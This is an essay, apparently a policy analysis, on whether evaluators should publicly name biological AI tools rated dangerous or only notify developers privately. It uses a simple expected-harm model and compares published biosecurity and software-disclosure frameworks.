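An assessor who leaves Tool A out of a public report can still publish totals for its category and privately notify its developers and a regulator. Public naming has to improve on that combination, which is harder than improving on silence. Suppose silence would leave 100 units of expected harm, a category-level report with private notification would cut this to 65, and public naming would cut it to 60 if it caused no extra misuse. Naming would then remove 40% of the harm compared with silence, but only about 8% (5 units out of 65) compared with the category-level report and private notification.

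The same correction applies to the danger of naming. A category-level report already encourages hostile readers to search for such systems, so assessors should count only the additional misuse that naming a system would cause.

In an Effective Altruism Forum post on biological information hazards, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish argue that telling one key researcher about an idea can sometimes bring almost all the benefits of sharing it while avoiding most of the risk. They also think people concerned about these hazards tend to overlook the risks of secrecy, such as laboratories continuing dangerous work with lax precautions because nobody warned them. Both points apply to Tool A, because its developers are easy to warn privately but its other users are not.

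### A simple model

This model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities. Let *L* be the expected harm from a system if the assessor publishes a category-level report and notifies the developer privately. Suppose public naming removes a fraction *g* of that harm through extra fixes and raises the number of misuse attempts by a fraction *k*. Expected harm is then *L*(1 − *g*)(1 + *k*), so naming reduces it only if *k* is less than *g*/(1 − *g*).

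| Harm removed by extra fixes (*g*) | Rise in misuse attempts that would cancel the benefit (*k*) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |

When *g* is 5%, a small increase in misuse is enough to cancel the benefit of naming. For example, if 19 people would have tried to misuse the tool anyway, the benefit is gone if naming it leads one more person to try.

*L* does not appear in the condition, so a more dangerous tool does not automatically strengthen the case for either side, but it does make the choice between them matter more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) makes the same point about publishing AI research, arguing that greater potential harm amplifies the security effects of disclosure, whether good or bad.

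The model treats every extra attempt as equally likely to succeed. People who needed a report to find the tool may be less skilled than those who found it themselves, in which case their attempts should count for less in *k*. Some of them would have used another dangerous tool instead, so part of the extra harm from this tool replaces harm from other tools.

The model also leaves out most of the argument for naming. To include it, let *B* be the net value of everything else that naming changes, in the same units as *L*. *B* includes the help to scientists and lawmakers and the relief for developers of harmless tools, minus the damage to a developer whose rating is wrong. It can also include changes in harm from other systems, such as when their developers become more careful. Naming is then worthwhile if *k* is less than (*g* + *B*/*L*)/(1 − *g*).

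With *g* at 5% and *B* worth a tenth of *L*, the limit on *k* rises from about 5% to about 16%. For a tool ten times as dangerous, with the same *B*, the limit is only about 6%. The benefits to science and law therefore matter most for less dangerous tools. Many people will object to measuring scientific convenience and possible deaths in the same units, but they can still use the formula to work out how large the other benefits would have to be to justify naming.

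### What makes *g* and *k* large or small

Shevlane and Dafoe list the facts that determine which side gains more from publication. For attackers, these include whether they would have acquired the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication most helps attackers in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. In the model, *k* depends on how many people are in that zone.

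To judge how much disclosure helps defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many more people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to spread. The answers determine *g*. For software flaws, all three factors favor disclosure. An open-weight tool is more like a master-key lock system. When a computer security researcher published a weakness in those systems in 2003, building owners had no complete remedy except to replace them, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

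Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, add that the risk of publicising information depends on both the number and the skill of likely attackers. If an assessor expects a few sophisticated attackers, easily discovered information can circulate widely, because they probably have it already. If the assessor expects many unskilled attackers, publicising even easily discovered information is risky, because many of them would not find it themselves. AI agents complicate this advice for biological tools because they help unskilled people both find a suitable tool, which lowers *k*, and run it, which raises *k*.

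Lewis and colleagues treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating it is usually worse than overestimating it. They also note that information clarifying the hazard is then very valuable. An assessor with a list of provisional Red ratings therefore has a reason to name the tools to laboratories that can test them, even if the public report omits the names.

### A famous open-weight model

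Suppose thousands of scientists use a model, anyone can download it, and people have argued about its risks in print for two years. If an assessment only adds a rating to that debate, *k* is close to zero, because an attacker who has heard of any biological tool has probably heard of this one. *g* is also close to zero, because the developers already know about the criticism and cannot recall the copies. Naming the model hardly changes the risk, so the decision depends on the other benefits. Naming it would let scientists check the rating and let lawmakers see whether a proposed rule covers the model.

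Supporters of withholding could reply that a model may be famous for its achievements without being widely known as dangerous, so a high rating would still link its name to a hazard. This is a good objection for some famous models, but not for a model that people already name when they discuss its dangers.

Published guidance differs on how much prior publicity should count. Lewis and colleagues consider information highly risky only if it adds significantly to the capacity for harm that is already widely available. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard the argument that a publication adds little to the existing literature, and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their rule is sensible for secrets, which last only if everyone keeps them, but less convincing for information that is already in print and cannot be withdrawn.

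The assessor should name this model, and gains nothing by waiting. If the assessment uncovers a new dangerous ability, the assessor should decide separately how to handle that finding. The assessor could discuss the known risks publicly and send the new result only to the people who need it.

### An obscure open-weight tool without safeguards

Tool A is a university project with few users outside its own field. Private warnings can prompt its developers and hosting sites to take much of the action available to them. If public naming removed another 5% of the harm but raised misuse attempts by 30%, expected harm would rise by about 24%. To justify naming, the benefits to science, law and fairness would have to outweigh that increase.

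The rise could be much larger than 30%. If hardly anyone would otherwise have thought of misusing Tool A, one extra person could double the number of attempts. Most of the expected harm would then come from the report.

Supporters of naming would point out that some users cannot be warned privately and that the rating may be wrong. A case from 2013 shows that the second concern is serious. Researchers reported finding a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence for security reasons. According to Lewis and colleagues, this limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

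But the correction came from sharing the strains with other laboratories, and an assessor can do something similar by giving Tool A's name to independent testers. It is therefore better to withhold the name from the public and make full use of the private channels. Without such channels, the case for withholding is much weaker, because nobody outside the assessing team can correct the rating or act on it.

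Waiting could make it safer to name Tool A, because the name becomes less useful to an attacker if better tools overtake it. But Lewis and colleagues point out that information can also become more hazardous as related technology gets cheaper. A name that few people could use this year may be useful to many more next year, so the assessor should review the decision on a set date without promising to publish the name.

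### A hosted tool whose developer can restrict access

When a tool runs only on its developer's servers, the two sides can largely agree on telling the developer first, waiting for a fix, checking that it works, and then publishing the name. Suppose the fix removes 90% of the harm and naming the tool raises misuse attempts by 30% whenever it happens. For every 100 units of expected harm without a fix, naming the tool early would add 30 units until the fix was ready, while naming it afterwards would add three.

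Delay therefore matters more here than for the famous model. The delay should last only as long as the developer needs, because scientists who rely on the tool still have an interest in the rating. SecureBio and OpenAI followed a similar order before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Those who favour withholding might still worry that a report on a repaired tool would lead people to an open one with the same ability. The assessor should check whether a close substitute exists and, if it does, publish the name without describing the ability in detail. Leaked weights or an older downloadable version would also let people get around the fix, making the case more like Tool A's.

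Hosting a tool also gives its developer a rare chance to measure *k*. NTI argues that managed access provides a foundation for overseeing how people use a tool. A developer with good records could compare the number of suspicious requests before and after the tool's name became public. The comparison would miss people who tried a different tool, and other news might affect the numbers, but it would be better evidence than assessors have now.

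### A developer that refuses to act

Suppose an assessor privately warns a developer and offers the evidence, but the developer refuses. The developer may be careless or may think the rating is wrong, so an independent expert should review the evidence before anyone treats the refusal as misconduct.

If the rating holds up, the developer's incentives matter. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) examine when governments should release information that could help terrorists. They note that the owner of a chemical plant would pay for repairs after an attack but probably not for all the illness and lost income in the surrounding area. The owner will therefore spend too little on protection, and publicity can create pressure to spend more. They credit public reports on weak defences at American nuclear plants with helping to overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards.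 The developer of a biological tool similarly bears little of the losses from an attack.

The comparison holds only if the developer can still reduce the danger. Suppose naming a tool would raise misuse attempts by 30%, whether the tool is hosted or has open weights. If publicity led the developer of a hosted tool to remove 40% of the resulting harm, expected harm would fall by 22%. If the tool had open weights and the developer could remove only 10%, expected harm would rise by 17%.

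The assessor should first approach anyone else who can require a change. CEPI asks for the name and version of each AI tool in a funding application, and the people it funds agree to report changes in the assessed risk as soon as reasonably possible. A private warning could therefore reach such a funder through the developer, although a developer who rejects the warning may see no change to report. Supporters of withholding would stop at these private steps, while those who favour naming would set a date after which the name becomes public.

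For a hosted tool, the date is reasonable if the private steps fail. Naming an open tool would mostly punish its developer while putting the public at risk. But if assessors withhold the name, developers of open tools would learn that they can refuse without public consequences. This drawback belongs in *B* because it affects every later assessment, and it could be large if refusals became common. An assessor could reduce it by publishing the number of warnings that developers rejected, which would give lawmakers a reason to make some responses compulsory.

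### The only tool in its category

When a category contains only one tool, reporting the category identifies the tool, so the two options are equivalent in the model. The useful comparison is between naming the tool and reporting a broader category. For example, an assessor could group the tool with nineteen related ones and report that one of the twenty is highly dangerous.

The broader category is good enough if a regulator would write the same rule for all twenty tools in it. If the danger comes from something that only this tool does, the report could lead to unnecessary rules for the other nineteen, and their developers would also come under suspicion. A supporter of naming would add that developers whom everyone can identify should at least have a public right of reply, which is awkward to exercise when the finding is officially anonymous.

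If a broader category would mislead readers, the assessor must either name the tool or leave the finding out of the public report. The choice depends on the same facts as before, chiefly whether the developer can restrict access. The report should leave out a finding about an obscure open tool, but it can name a hosted tool that has been repaired.

If new tools join the category, it may no longer point to a single tool. But if an early report says that the category contains one dangerous tool, readers can still look up which tool was in it at the time, so the assessor has to use the broader category from the start.

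### Whether published rules give the same answers

Two published frameworks give more formal procedures. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, set out 26 questions that RAND's Meselson Center developed for deciding what to publish from its own research. Researchers score likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5, and a grid turns the scores into a risk group:

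| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Publish the results without hazardous details |
| High | Do the research but share the results only with people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

The framework gives methods and sensitive datasets as examples of details to remove. An assessor would have to decide whether a list of dangerous tools counts as a sensitive dataset.

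Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid handles unlikely but severe events badly. It can give the same likelihood score to probabilities of 0.01% and 1%, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. For such events, they suggest calculating expected value more directly, as the model above attempts to do. They also report an expert's warning that information is very difficult to control once a government has it, so *L* should include the risk of a leak from private notification.

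The other procedure comes from CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software security flaws. Its *Coordinator Publication Decision* covers 27 situations, each a combination of how cooperative the supplier is, how much attackers are exploiting the flaw, and how much a notice would add to public knowledge. CERT/CC normally supports keeping a flaw secret for an initial 45 days. After that, it publishes in every situation where its notice would be the first public account.

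The next table compares CERT/CC's rules with those of Lewis and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum. None of them discusses these invented systems, so the table's answers are inferences.

| System | Lewis and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | CERT/CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous open-weight model | Name it | Name it if the results add no serious risk | Usually publish nothing |
| Obscure open-weight tool | Withhold the name | Its two passages conflict | Publish if the finding is new |
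| Hosted tool with a cooperative developer | Tell the developer first | Name it after the fix | Publish if the finding is new |
| Developer that refuses to act | No specific rule | Possibly name it after a set period | Publish if the finding is new |

CERT/CC's approach is almost the opposite of the biological guidance for the first two systems, because a new warning about a software flaw lets users protect themselves, but one about a biological tool may mainly help attackers.

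A supplier's refusal to cooperate also changes CERT/CC's decision in only two of the nine situations. It publishes in four when the supplier cooperates and in six when the supplier does not. In both of the additional situations, attackers already have a public method or are exploiting the flaw. Copying this rule for biological tools could mean waiting until someone had shown how to misuse one. A better idea to borrow is for analysts to agree in advance which new facts would change a decision not to publish, and then watch for them.

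Other guidance largely leaves open whether to name systems. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* (2026) tells research funders to check whether applicants have a plan for handling sensitive findings before publication. But it excludes proposals for AI-enabled biological design that could lead to physical products, which NTI says a forthcoming framework will cover. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends developing criteria for when to redact or delay methodological details.

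American policy has traditionally offered little between openness and secrecy. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes a 1985 presidential directive under which fundamental research is either open or classified, with redaction possible only through export controls. A July 2026 White House policy may create a forum for developing intermediate options for AI. It provides for an interagency group to monitor developments where AI meets biology, including purely computational research, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).
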